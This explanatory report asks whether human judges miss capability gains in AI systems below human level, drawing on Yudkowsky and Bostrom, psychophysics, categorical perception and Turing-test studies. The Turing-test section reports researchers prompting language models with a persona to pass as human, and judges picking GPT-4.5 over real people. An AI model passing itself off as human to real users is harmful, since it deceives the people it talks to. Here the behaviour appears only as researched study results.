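# Do human evaluators systematically miss capability gains in systems below human level?

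## What is the claim, and what would count as missing a gain?

People often judge AI systems by their output. Listeners rate synthetic voices, bilingual readers score machine translations, and chatbot users pick the better of two answers. Developers use these judgements to decide whether a new version is an improvement, and the public uses much looser ones to decide whether the field is progressing. The judgements are useful only if they change when the systems change.

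Some writers on AI suspect that people's judgments of weak systems hardly change as those systems improve. Someone who reads a terrible translation and then a merely bad one may notice only that both are bad, and miss the improvement until the system approaches human level. If this happened regularly, steady progress would look like a long stagnation followed by a leap. No published study seems to have measured this directly. The evidence consists of theories of perception, experiments that cover part of the capability range, and the historical record.

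In this report, capability means how well a system can do a particular kind of task, measured where possible without relying on anyone's impression. Human level means how well a stated group of people does the same task. The choice of group matters because a chess program that matches casual players is still far below grandmasters.

### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) lists reasons why AI might appear to make a sudden jump. Most are reasons for a real jump, such as a system that starts to improve itself, but the last is an illusion. Yudkowsky argued that people think of the "village idiot" and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, when the two are almost the same point on a scale of all possible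 minds. Anything duller than a dull human then looks simply "dumb". AI could creep past the mouse and the chimpanzee and still seem dumb, because it could not yet speak fluently or write a scientific paper. Then it would cross the whole human range in a month or so, and everyone would be astonished.

The chapter's draft also explains why people might see things this way. We tend to notice the differences between individual humans and overlook what all humans share. Psychologists summarise these differences in a statistic called *g*, which captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Yudkowsky (2006) compared measuring *g* to measuring millimetre differences in height among a species of giants. He called the range from village idiot to Einstein a small dot on the range from amoeba to human.

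The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted the arrow passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) and applied it to what he called recalcitrance, how much a system resists efforts to improve it. He suggested that if a human-centred view leads people to underestimate gains in systems below human level, they will think AI is harder to improve than it is. They will also overlook its progress, so the arrival of human-level machines will seem sudden. Bostrom offered this as a possibility, in a single paragraph, with no data. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* and repeated only the other half of the comparison, that Einstein is probably closer to the village idiot than to a superintelligence.

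The passage is still quoted despite having little support. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) reproduces it in full while arguing that superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky was more cautious than some who repeat him. He immediately added that he did not find this exact scenario plausible, mostly because he did not expect a self-improving AI to advance at a slow, steady pace.

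### Two ideas in one picture

The picture of the arrow combines a claim about where minds lie on a scale with a claim about what people can see. The apparent jump depends on both. If the human range were wide, an AI would take a long time to cross it, and people would have plenty of time to notice. If people could see progress among weak systems clearly, an AI's arrival at the human range would not surprise them, however narrow that range was.

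Most of the argument since has been about the scale. In a blog post, *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew the everyday line from village idiot to Einstein next to a longer one, on which mouse, chimp, idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, so their designs differ very little. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be far to the right. Neither man's line had units. In another blog post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander suggested several possible units, including the number of neurons, the amount of evolutionary work and performance on various tasks, and thought the human range would be small on any of them. Counting discoveries in physics would instead put Einstein far to the right, as Hofstadter did.

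Intelligence may not fall on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* proposes a nonlinear model of AI intelligence, on which a system can make mistakes and still have outstanding general ability, or score excellently on an IQ test without having broad ability. Even *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, grants that animal intelligence is not one quantity, but maintains that humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees.

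We can ask whether human judges miss gains without assuming that the human range is narrow. We only need a scale for one task at a time. We know how long machines took to cross the human range in particular games, but we can infer little from that alone about whether anyone could have noticed their progress beforehand.

### Three different ways to miss a gain

The question about judges is itself ambiguous. People who say that "nobody noticed" AI improving could mean at least three things.

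The claim could mean that judges cannot tell weak systems apart. If this discrimination claim is right, people shown the output of a poor system and of a slightly less poor one will do little better than guess which is which. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a 2014 post by the researcher Katja Grace for an online reading group, took Bostrom this way, describing his argument as saying that we might be biased to "not notice growth in dumb-seeming entities".

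They could also mean that judges see the difference but give it little weight. A user may know that this year's chatbot makes fewer mistakes than last year's and still not care, because neither can do the job. Yudkowsky's chapter moves towards this claim immediately after the arrow passage, where he repeats the old complaint that people stop counting a milestone as "AI" once a machine reaches it. Giving a gain little weight is less obviously a bias than failing to see it. If a translation is useless to a reader until nine sentences in ten are right, the reader can reasonably give no credit for usefulness when the number rises from two in ten to three. That judgment becomes an error only if somebody treats it as a measure of progress.

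Or they could mean that people fail to foresee what comes next. Alexander's version is about this kind of error. In it, forecasters treat the gap between a mouse and a chimp as about equal to the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, and so they expect AI progress to have the wrong shape. This foresight claim could be true even of a forecaster who puts every existing system in the right order, with the right distances between them, since they might still be wrong about how far away the next landmark is.

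Evidence for one of these failures may not be evidence for another. A person astonished by a new model failed to foresee the gain, but might still have ranked all the earlier models correctly if asked. The remedies also differ. More judges or a more sensitive test would help with poor discrimination, but not with a user who sees the gain and thinks it is worthless.

Another case looks similar but should not count as missing a gain. Bostrom imagined an AI that combines a set of specialised tricks with a general reasoner, which contributes nothing as long as the tricks give better answers. Engineers could improve the general reasoner for years without affecting the output, until it overtook the tricks and the whole system suddenly started to improve. The commenter in Grace's reading group put this argument in the same class as the one about bias, since in both cases people mistake a system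 that is easy to improve for one that is hard to improve. But in Bostrom's example, capability at the task did stay flat before the reasoner overtook the tricks, so a judge who reported no improvement during that time was right.

### A measure of discrimination

The discrimination claim is the easiest of the three to state exactly. Let θ be a system's capability, measured independently of the judges. Let R(θ) be the mean rating that judges give to systems of that capability, and let σ(θ) be the spread (the standard deviation) of the individual ratings around that mean. The slope R′(θ) is then the amount by which the mean rating rises for each extra unit of capability. Dividing the slope by the spread gives the discriminability per unit of capability:

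R′(θ) / σ(θ)

The claim is that this quantity is lower for systems well below human level than for systems near it.

For two actual systems, discriminability is the difference between their mean ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. A value of 0 means the two systems have the same mean rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a value of 1 means that a random rating of the better system is higher than a random rating of the worse one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

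A related term, compression, concerns only the slope. Ratings are compressed where equal steps in capability produce smaller differences in judgement than elsewhere in the range. Compression is different from poor discriminability, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that four systems take a test of 100 questions with fixed answers. System A gets 20 right, B gets 30, C gets 80 and D gets 90. A group of university students averages 90, so D is at human level for that group. Judges who have not seen the scores then rate each system's output from 0 to 100. C and D receive mean ratings of 60 and 72, with a spread of 12, so their discriminability is 12/12, or 1. The two weak systems are also ten questions apart. Here are three ways the judges might rate them:

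| Ratings of the weak pair | Mean for A | Mean for B | Spread | Discriminability | Chance that a rating of B beats one of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, usual disagreement | 10 | 13 | 12 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Compressed, little disagreement | 10 | 13 | 3 | 1.0 | 76% |
| Not compressed, more disagreement | 20 | 32 | 24 | 0.5 | 64% |

If ratings are compressed and raters disagree as much as usual, the claim is true. Each extra correct answer adds 0.025 to discriminability at the bottom of the range and 0.1 near human level. A large enough panel would still detect the difference between A and B, but it would need about sixteen times as many ratings to be as confident as it is about the difference between C and D.

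When the judges disagree little, the mean ratings are as compressed as before, and A and B would look almost identical on a chart. But the judges agree so closely about bad output that they separate A from B as reliably as they separate C from D, so they have not missed the gain. The last row shows the reverse. The ratings rise by the same 12 points at the bottom as at the top, so a chart of the means would show no problem, but half of the discriminability is lost because the judges disagree about how bad the bad systems are. Testing the claim therefore requires the spread of the ratings as well as their means.

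The definition leaves open what happens above human level, so it doesn't settle whether the problem is specific to weak systems. In the blog post where he drew the two lines, Yudkowsky remarked that a chimp could not tell Einstein from the village idiot. If he is right, judges also struggle to tell apart minds well above their own. They would then discriminate best near their own level and less well further from it in either direction, and the problem with weak systems would be their distance from the judge rather than their weakness. Data from below human level alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

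### Why the judges cannot supply the scale

All of this requires a value of θ that does not come from the judges. Suppose the researchers in the example had no test and used the mean ratings as their measure of capability. In the first row of the table, A and B would be 3 units apart, and C and D would be 12 units apart. The mean rating would rise by one point per unit everywhere, because capability would be measured by the rating itself. The compression would disappear, and A's developers would conclude that the step to B was small.

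A scale built from choices between pairs of systems has the same flaw, but it is harder to see. The scale sets the distance between two systems by how often judges prefer one to the other. If judges cannot tell A from B, they split their votes evenly and the scale puts A and B in the same place, so a gain that the judges missed looks the same as no gain.

So the test needs some outside measure, such as the number of questions answered correctly or games won, that could show the claim to be false. Even with such a measure, it is partly a matter of choice whether ten questions at the bottom of a test count as the same amount of capability as ten at the top.

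### Three ways of asking

The answer may also depend on what researchers ask the judges to do. In absolute rating, a judge gives each system a mark on a fixed scale. Speech researchers, for example, use the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' marks on a five-point quality scale. Such ratings provide R and σ directly, but a judge may never compare the two systems side by side and has to decide alone what a "2" means.

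In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs together and picks the better one. This is the most direct test of whether judges can tell two systems apart. If they pick the more capable of two weak systems only half the time, they cannot. If they pick it nine times in ten but give both systems the lowest mark when rating each alone, they can see the difference but their ratings don't show it, either because the scale has no room at the bottom or because the judges didn't think the difference was worth a mark. Pairwise comparison also makes the task somewhat easier, because judges know there is a difference to look for, while people who meet a new system in ordinary life do not.

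Judges report less when they only decide whether a conversation or voice came from a human or a machine. Suppose weak systems A and B pass as human with 1% and 2% of judges, while stronger systems C and D pass with 30% and 45%. If "human" is scored as 1 and "machine" as 0, the same formula gives a discriminability of about 0.08 for the weak pair and 0.31 for the strong pair. The claim predicts this pattern, but it would appear even if every judge could see that B was better than A, because a judge who is sure that both are machines must give them the same verdict.

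## Does the Weber–Fechner law predict that judges miss gains in weak systems?

If people find it harder to tell two weak systems apart than two strong ones, the reason may lie in how perception works. The Weber–Fechner law, from psychophysics (the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli), describes how large a difference must be before people notice it. The law could support or contradict the claim that judges miss gains in weak systems, depending on what judges respond to in a system's output.

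### From lifted weights to a logarithm

Ernst Heinrich Weber, an anatomist in Leipzig, studied the smallest differences that people could detect between weights, between the lengths of lines and between sounds. He found that what matters is the size of the difference relative to the starting value. Let I be the strength of a stimulus and ΔI the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer detects at a set rate, often 75% of the time. Weber's law is then

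ΔI / I = k

where k is a constant called the Weber fraction. A teaching page, RIT's *Weber's Law*, gives an example in which k is 0.1. Someone holding 2 kg notices an extra 0.2 kg, but someone holding 5 kg needs an extra 0.5 kg.

In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*, turned this rule about differences into a scale of sensation. The idea is to treat every just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation and count the steps. Start at the threshold I₀, the weakest stimulus that anyone can detect. Each step multiplies the stimulus by 1 + k, so after n steps

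I = I₀(1 + k)ⁿ, and therefore n = ln(I/I₀) / ln(1 + k)

Fechner wrote the change in sensation from a very small change in the stimulus as dS = c·dI/I and integrated to get S = c·ln(I/I₀), so sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Going from 10 to 11 adds as much sensation as going from 100 to 110. Adding 10 to a stimulus of 10 raises its base-10 logarithm by 0.301, while adding 10 to a stimulus of 1,000 raises it by 0.0043.

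Fechner's critics have attacked his mathematics and his use of just noticeable differences ever since, as Dzhafarov and Colonius recount. The best-known rival came from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who asked people to give numbers to sensations directly. Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, reported that for brightness, loudness, heaviness, length and duration, equal ratios of stimulus produce equal ratios of sensation. That makes sensation a power of the stimulus:

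S = c·Iᵃ

The exponent a varies widely. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) cites 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. Doubling the intensity of the light makes it look about 1.3 times as bright, while doubling the intensity of the shock makes it feel about 11 times as strong.

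An exponent like the one for shocks would seem to produce the pattern that Yudkowsky described. Suppose that judged quality grew as the 3.5th power of capability, on a scale where a capability of 100 earns a rating of 100. Systems with capabilities of 10 and 20 would get ratings of 0.03 and 0.4, while systems with capabilities of 80 and 90 would get 46 and 69. On a chart of these ratings, the gain from 10 to 20 would be barely visible.

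But compressed ratings can still separate weak systems if judges agree closely enough, as the earlier table of ratings showed. Zhou and colleagues measure sensitivity as the slope of the average internal response divided by its spread, which is the same quantity as the discriminability R′(θ)/σ(θ) defined earlier. If the average response is Iᵃ and the spread grows in proportion to the average, then

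sensitivity ∝ a·Iᵃ⁻¹ / Iᵃ = a / I

This is Weber's law whatever the exponent, so a steep power law for ratings doesn't by itself make judges miss gains. Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up* that Weber's law concerns discrimination, while Stevens's law concerns the form of the scale. Only Weber's law bears directly on whether judges can tell weak systems apart.

### Successes or errors?

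To apply Weber's law to AI systems, we have to decide what counts as the stimulus. Suppose k = 0.2. If judges respond to capability, a system that scores 10 on a test has to gain only 2 points to look better, but a system that scores 80 has to gain 16. Small gains would then be easiest to see in weak systems, contrary to the claim that judges miss them there.

If judges respond to the number of errors, the prediction reverses, and gains are hardest to see in weak systems. If the smallest noticeable change is 20%, a text with 40 errors must lose 8 to look better, while a text with 5 errors must lose only 1.

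Both predictions come from the same law with the same constant. On a test of 100 questions, where every question that a system doesn't get right is an error, they look like this:

| Score | Errors | Gain needed if judges respond to the score | Gain needed if judges respond to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2 | 18 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| 80 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 95 | 5 | 19 (only 5 are possible) | 1 |

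In the bottom row, the capability version implies that a system scoring 95 would need to gain 19 points for judges to notice, so no judge could ever see it improve. That seems wrong, because a single typo stands out when you proofread a nearly clean page. The error version has a similar problem in the top row. If a program that has produced only gibberish produces its first sensible sentence, people probably notice the sentence without working out how much it reduces the errors.

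Perhaps judges notice whichever is rarer, a system's successes or its errors. To notice an improvement, they would then need only the smaller of the two gains in each row. They would have the most trouble with mid-level systems and could tell the weakest systems apart fairly easily.

Judges might also respond to the distance between a system's output and good human work. Below human level, this is much like responding to the number of errors. Above human level, the distance grows as systems improve, so judges should get worse at telling systems apart the further those systems are above it. If judges respond to errors alone, they should keep getting better at telling systems apart until the output is perfect.

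Even under the error version, whether judges miss gains in weak systems depends on how we measure progress. Going from 40 errors to 32 is as noticeable as going from 5 to 4, because both changes remove a fifth of the errors. Halving the errors takes about three noticeable steps whether a system starts with 90 or 10. A developer who measured progress by the percentage of errors removed would therefore find judges equally sensitive at every level. Judges are less sensitive to gains in weak systems only if we count each extra correct answer as the same amount of capability, which may be sensible but doesn't follow from Weber's law.

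The capability version overstates judges' sensitivity at the very bottom of the range. Taken literally, it implies that a judge can detect an almost infinitely small gain in an almost useless system. But Fechner's formula starts at a threshold, below which people perceive nothing, and Zhou and colleagues note that both Weber's law and Stevens's law fail at low intensities. A common correction adds a constant to the stimulus, so that the just noticeable difference stops shrinking near zero. Even if judges respond to capability, they could therefore miss gains in a system whose output is still too poor to register.

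### What people see in a scatterplot

The closest measured parallel is how people judge correlation in scatterplots. A scatterplot shows two quantities as dots, and the correlation r measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. At r = 0 there is no linear relation, and at r = 1 the dots lie exactly on a line. Judging correlation is a little like judging a text, because the viewer has to form an overall impression of how close something complicated is to perfect. Unlike the quality of a text, correlation has an exact value.

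Rensink and Baldridge (2010), in *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, showed 20 people pairs of plots with 100 dots each and asked which plot was more highly correlated. The correlations differed by 0.1 at first. Each right answer narrowed the gap by 0.01 and each wrong answer widened it by 0.03, which drives a viewer towards the difference that they get right 75% of the time. A new pair of plots appeared on every trial, so nobody could succeed by remembering a particular dot. Averaged over the viewers, the just noticeable difference followed a straight line:

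JND(r) = k(1/b − r), with k = 0.24 and b = 0.907

Here r is the average correlation of the two plots. The formula gives a just noticeable difference of about 0.26 when r is near 0 and 0.05 when r is 0.9, so people could see a difference about five times smaller at the higher correlation. The error version predicts this pattern. The constant b keeps the just noticeable difference above zero at r = 1.

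The same people then adjusted a plot until its correlation seemed halfway between two others, and repeated this to fill in a whole scale. Adding up just noticeable differences, as Fechner did, predicts that perceived correlation should be

g(r) = ln(1 − br) / ln(1 − b)

The adjustments fitted this curve well with b = 0.875, close to the value from the discrimination test. On the fitted curve, the plot that looks halfway between no correlation and a perfect one has r = 0.74. The step from 0 to 0.1 covers about 4% of the perceived range, while the step from 0.9 to 1 covers about 25%. Earlier studies summarised by Rensink and Baldridge found that people see essentially no correlation below 0.2. Someone watching a correlation rise steadily from 0 to 1 would therefore see very little change for a long time before seeing a large one.

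The result has held up well. In *Ranking Visualizations of Correlation Using Weber's Law* (2014), Harrison, Yang and colleagues recruited 1,687 people online and found that the law described average judgements for nine kinds of chart, including line charts and donut charts. In *The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots* (2016), Rensink repeated the original experiment and got k = 0.21 and b = 0.90. The pattern was much the same with only 25 dots, a squashed cloud, or dots spread evenly instead of bunched in the middle, though viewers needed larger differences when there were fewer dots.

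The exact formula is less certain than the direction of the effect. Kay and Heer (2015) reanalysed the online data in *Beyond Weber's Law* and objected that averaging across people before fitting a line discards the differences between them. When they modelled individual responses, a curve in which the logarithm of the just noticeable difference falls steadily with r fitted better than Weber's straight line, although people still discriminated better at high correlations.

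The just noticeable difference is proportional to 1 − br, which is roughly the distance from a perfect correlation. Rensink therefore suggests that viewers may be responding to how widely the dots scatter and inferring the correlation from that. A judge who assessed a machine's output in a similar way would be counting its errors.

The choice of unit matters here as well. Statisticians often square r, because r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Converting the fitted law from r to r² removes most of the pattern:

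| Average r | Just noticeable difference in r | The same difference in r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Measured in r, the threshold falls to a quarter of its starting value, but measured in r², it rises slightly before it falls. Rensink and Baldridge found that a simple r² curve also fit the average perceived correlations reasonably well, although it fit individual viewers' perceptions much worse than the logarithm did. Whether people are poor at seeing weak correlations therefore depends partly on whether we think the step from r = 0.1 to 0.2 is as large as the step from 0.8 to 0.9.

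In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (August 2026), Reda, Sharma and colleagues reproduced the human pattern without modelling human attitudes. They reduced each scatterplot image to about a thousand statistics of the kind that early visual areas of the brain seem to compute, such as the strength of edges at various angles and scales. They trained a simple linear classifier on these statistics to pick which of two images had the higher correlation, using the true correlations, not human judgements, as training labels. At all six starting correlations, from 0.3 to 0.8, the classifier's thresholds fell within or right next to the confidence intervals for people's average thresholds. Its threshold at r = 0.4 was about 0.1, somewhat smaller than Rensink and Baldridge's formula gives, but its thresholds decreased in the same way as the correlation rose.

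The classifier has no attitude toward weak correlations and no category for "bad" plots. If it has the same trouble as people, then much of the trouble probably comes from the images and the way early vision summarises them. Similarly, judges with no prejudice against weak systems might miss a small improvement in a garbled text because the rest of the garble hides it. That would still be a failure to tell better output from worse, but telling judges to be more open-minded wouldn't fix it.

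### Why would perception work like this?

One explanation is that the brain spends its limited resources on the things it meets most often. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, worked out what this efficient-coding idea implies for a population of noisy neurons. The population has a fixed number of cells, N, and a limit on its total firing rate, F. If p(s) is how often a stimulus value s occurs, the arrangement that carries the most information puts cells in proportion to p(s). The smallest difference that an observer could then detect is

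δ(s) ∝ 1 / (N√F · p(s))

A value that occurs four times as often should have a threshold one quarter the size. Weber's law is the special case in which larger values are rarer, with the frequency p(s) proportional to 1/s, so the threshold δ(s) is proportional to s.

Ganguli and Simoncelli compared the theory with data on the pitch of sounds, the rate at which sounds fluctuate, the orientation of edges, the fineness of visual patterns and the speed of moving images. For most of these, they measured how often each value occurred in photographs or recordings, and these measurements predicted people's thresholds well. The evidence on speed is weaker, because how often each speed occurs was hard to measure and they had to estimate it from the thresholds.

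Applied loosely to AI, the theory suggests that judges should be best at telling apart outputs of the quality they see most often. Most people read far more competent prose than garbled prose, so they should make finer distinctions among competent texts. That agrees with the claim that judges miss gains in weak systems, but only because bad output is unfamiliar to them. A translator who regularly corrects raw machine output should be much better at ranking bad translations than someone who reads only published books. People should also have trouble telling apart outputs from systems far above human level if those outputs are equally unfamiliar.

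Judging a translation is very different from what Ganguli and Simoncelli tested. They describe their results as limited to single stimulus variables and call the extension to several attributes at once "not straightforward". They also accept that efficient coding fits early sensory processing better than more specialised later stages, and understanding a translation goes well beyond early sensory processing.

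A logarithmic internal scale also doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it to tell magnitudes apart. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found that language models represent numbers, durations and distances on a nearly logarithmic scale. In text like their training data, small numbers are far more common than large ones, roughly as the theory requires. But the two main models did no better than chance at saying which of two durations or distances was larger. Although language models aren't people, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring what judges can discriminate from a theory of how they represent it.

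### Quality has no kilograms

The serious objection to applying these laws to judges is that the quality of an answer has no physical unit. Weber could put his weights on a scale, but a judge of translations has to consider accuracy, grammar, tone and perhaps readability, and a new system may improve on one of these while getting worse on another. Even errors are a poor unit, since fixing eight misplaced commas improves a translation less than restoring eight missing "nots". Stevens claimed his power law only for what he called "quantitative" kinds of perception, such as loudness and length, and it isn't obvious that quality is one of them.

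The law also can't predict whether judges will miss gains in weak systems unless we choose the stimulus before looking at the data. Otherwise, we can explain missed gains by saying that judges were responding to errors, and noticed gains by saying that they were responding to capability.

Rensink and Baldridge faced a version of this objection, since a cloud of 100 dots is also complex. They replied that a complex picture can convey a simple quantity, and their results support this. But their viewers knew exactly which property to judge and practised beforehand, unlike someone asked whether a chatbot is any good. Reda and colleagues argue that findings about one kind of chart often fail to apply to another, which gives us little reason to expect them to apply to prose.

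Even for simple magnitudes, the law has many exceptions. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a meta-analysis, found that animals' discrimination was close to Weber's law on average but varied widely between studies. In a few studies, discrimination became easier as magnitudes rose, the reverse of what the law predicts.

We also don't know how large the effect would be. The Weber fraction of 0.2 in the examples above is close to the values for scatterplots, but Rensink and Baldridge give a typical range of 0.02 to 0.08 for simple physical properties. At 0.05, removing only 2 errors from a text with 40 would be enough to make it look better. Judges would still be less sensitive to gains in weak systems than in strong ones, but they would miss few real improvements.

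The psychophysics is a reason to take the claim seriously, but only weak evidence that it is true. I put more weight on direct tests. In one, deleting two words from a poor translation often made little difference, which fits the error version.

Fechner's method offers a better test than his formula. He insisted that psychologists could measure just noticeable differences even where Weber's law fails, and build a scale from whatever relation they found. Researchers could plant 40, 20 or 5 errors of the same kind in otherwise good translations, then find how many they must remove before three in four readers pick the improved version. If that number falls in proportion to the number planted, Weber's law holds for error counts, at least for that kind of error. If it stays the same, Weber's law doesn't describe how readers judge these translations.

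## Do judges put all weak systems into one "not human" category?

Under Weber's law, sensitivity changes smoothly along a scale. But sorting things into categories can produce a sharper pattern, which psychologists call categorical perception, where members of the same category seem alike and members of different categories seem far apart. Much of the research on it concerns speech. If judges sort AI systems into "machine" and "could be a person", a chatbot could improve for decades within the first category with few people noticing.

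### A row of syllables

In 1957 the psychologist Alvin Liberman and three colleagues tested whether listeners can tell two sounds apart more easily when they hear them as different speech sounds, such as "b" and "d". They synthesised a series of syllables that changed in equal acoustic steps from "b" through "d" to "g", and gave listeners two tasks.

In the labelling task, listeners heard one syllable at a time, from a row in which the sounds changed evenly, and called it b, d or g. *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* reports that the chance of hearing "b" dropped rapidly at one point in the row, and that "d" gave way to "g" just as suddenly further along. In the discrimination task, listeners heard two syllables, A and B, then a third, X, and had to pick which of the two was identical to X. Their accuracy peaked where the labels changed.

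A simpler example is the sounds "b" and "p", which differ in voice onset time, the delay between opening the lips and starting to voice the vowel. The delay is around 0 milliseconds for "b" and 60 for "p", with the boundary at about 20. *Moving away from deficiency models* compares two pairs that are both 20 milliseconds apart. Listeners are poor at telling 40 from 60, since both sound like "p", but good at telling 10 from 30, since the boundary falls between them.

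On the strictest version of the theory, listeners keep only the label and lose the sound. We can then predict the second task from the first. Suppose a listener calls A "b" with probability p₁ and B "b" with probability p₂. She silently labels all three sounds, picks the match if A and B got different labels, and guesses if they got the same one. Adding up the cases gives

P(correct) = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₂)²

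If a listener calls one sound "b" 95% of the time and the other 85% of the time, she will match X correctly 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. If she calls them "b" 80% and 20% of the time, she will get 68% right.

Real listeners usually do better than that within a category, according to *How musical experience affects tone perception efficiency*, but how much better can vary between categories. In *Speech Perception Deficits in Mandarin-Speaking School-Aged Children with Poor Reading Comprehension*, the comparison group of 31 Mandarin-speaking children who read normally heard pairs of sounds from an eight-step series running from "pa" to "ta". They reported a difference for 59% of the neighbouring pairs that straddled the boundary, 12% of those within "pa" and 40% of those within "ta". They also reported a difference for 15% of identical pairs, so they apparently heard no differences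 within "pa" but quite a lot within "ta".

### Did the listeners hear the difference?

Nobody is born with a category for chatbots, so the comparison with AI works only if people can learn such categories, which they probably can. *Categorical perception and language evolution* describes how babies seem able to tell apart the sounds of every language, and with exposure start to group together sounds that their own language doesn't contrast. The review also cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad for the view that categorical perception occurs across the senses.

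In 1994, the cognitive scientist Robert Goldstone trained adults to sort squares by properties such as size and brightness. They became better at telling apart squares from different groups, but no worse at telling apart squares within a group by the property they had sorted on. If judges of AI learn the same way, they gain sensitivity at the human boundary and lose none among weak systems. That would still fit the claim as defined earlier, because discriminability would be lower for weak systems than for systems near human level, but it would be odd to call it blindness.

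Other researchers doubt that the effect is perceptual. The speech researcher Bob McMurray argued in 2022 that categorical perception is a myth. He argued that listeners hear fine differences within a category, and that the classic tasks hide this, partly because a label is easier to remember than a sound. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* describes an older compromise, in which people have both a continuous and a categorical way of listening. The peak also depends on the experiment. *Internal structure of intonational categories* cites work on English vowels in which sensitivity near the boundary varied with the range of sounds in each block of trials.

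The dispute affects when judges would miss a gain in AI. If labelling and memory are the cause, judges should easily distinguish two bad chatbots side by side but struggle if they see them five years apart. A person who tried one bot in 2011 and another in 2016 may remember only that both were obviously bots. Most people who followed AI casually were in that position.

### The Turing test is a labelling task

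Categorical perception predicts that judges will easily tell two AI systems apart when only one could pass for a person, but will struggle when both are plainly machines or both are convincing. The error version of Weber's law also predicts that judges will struggle with two weak systems, but that two convincing systems will be even easier to tell apart than a pair in which only one is convincing.

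In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with one hidden partner or two at once and decides who is human. A system's pass rate is the share of games in which the judge takes it for the human.

This reproduces only the labelling half of the 1957 experiment. Nobody asks the judges to tell one machine from another, so equal pass rates for two systems wouldn't show that the systems seemed alike to them.

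### ELIZA against the language models

The best series of results comes from the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who included the same weak program, ELIZA, each time. ELIZA was written in the 1960s. It matches patterns in the user's text and answers from templates in the style of a psychotherapist.

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports 4,730 games in which volunteers from social media talked for up to five minutes with either a person or a machine. The machines included 45 combinations of an OpenAI language model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4), a prompt and a randomness setting. The best GPT-4 combination passed 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people. ELIZA passed 22% of the time and the best GPT-3.5 combination 20%.

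Taken alone, these figures fit the theory very well. GPT-3.5 came more than half a century after ELIZA and can summarise an article and write working code, yet its pass rate was no higher. GPT-4 arrived a few months later, and the rate more than doubled.

The pattern did not hold in the next experiment. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, preregistered their predictions and randomly assigned 500 paid participants, who each played one game. ELIZA again passed 22% of the time, and people passed 67% of the time. GPT-4 rose only slightly, to 54%, but GPT-3.5 rose much more, to 50%.

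The later GPT-3.5 was a newer version of the same kind of system. The main change was that both models now used an adapted form of the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4. The new prompt can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-3.5 had already been given the original form in 2023 and passed in only 14% of games. That was only 28 games, but a system with a true pass rate of 50% would very rarely do so badly. The change of judges probably mattered too.

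Jones and Bergen expected GPT-4 to beat GPT-3.5. The theory also predicts this, since judges should be best at telling systems apart near the boundary between "human" and "not human". Jones and Bergen found no reliable difference, but with about 100 games for each model, they could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

The third study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), used Turing's original arrangement. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and picked the one they thought was human, so a pass rate of 50% means that judges could not tell them apart. The 284 participants were students and paid online workers. Some models received a "persona" prompt with instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Others received only some background facts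 and an instruction to seem human in a Turing test.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real human. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, which never received the persona in this study, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA (23%).

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. GPT-5 passed 59% of the time, and ELIZA's pass rate fell to 17%.

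| Partner | 2023, one partner | 2024, one partner | 2026, beside a person, 5 minutes | 2026, beside a person, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% (best prompt) | 50% | | |
| GPT-4 | 50% (best prompt) | 54% | | |
| GPT-4o, no persona | | | 21% | |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | | | 36% | |
| GPT-4.5, persona | | | 73% | |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | | | 38% | |
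| Llama 3.1, persona | | | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5, persona | | | | 59% |
| People | 66% | 67% | | |

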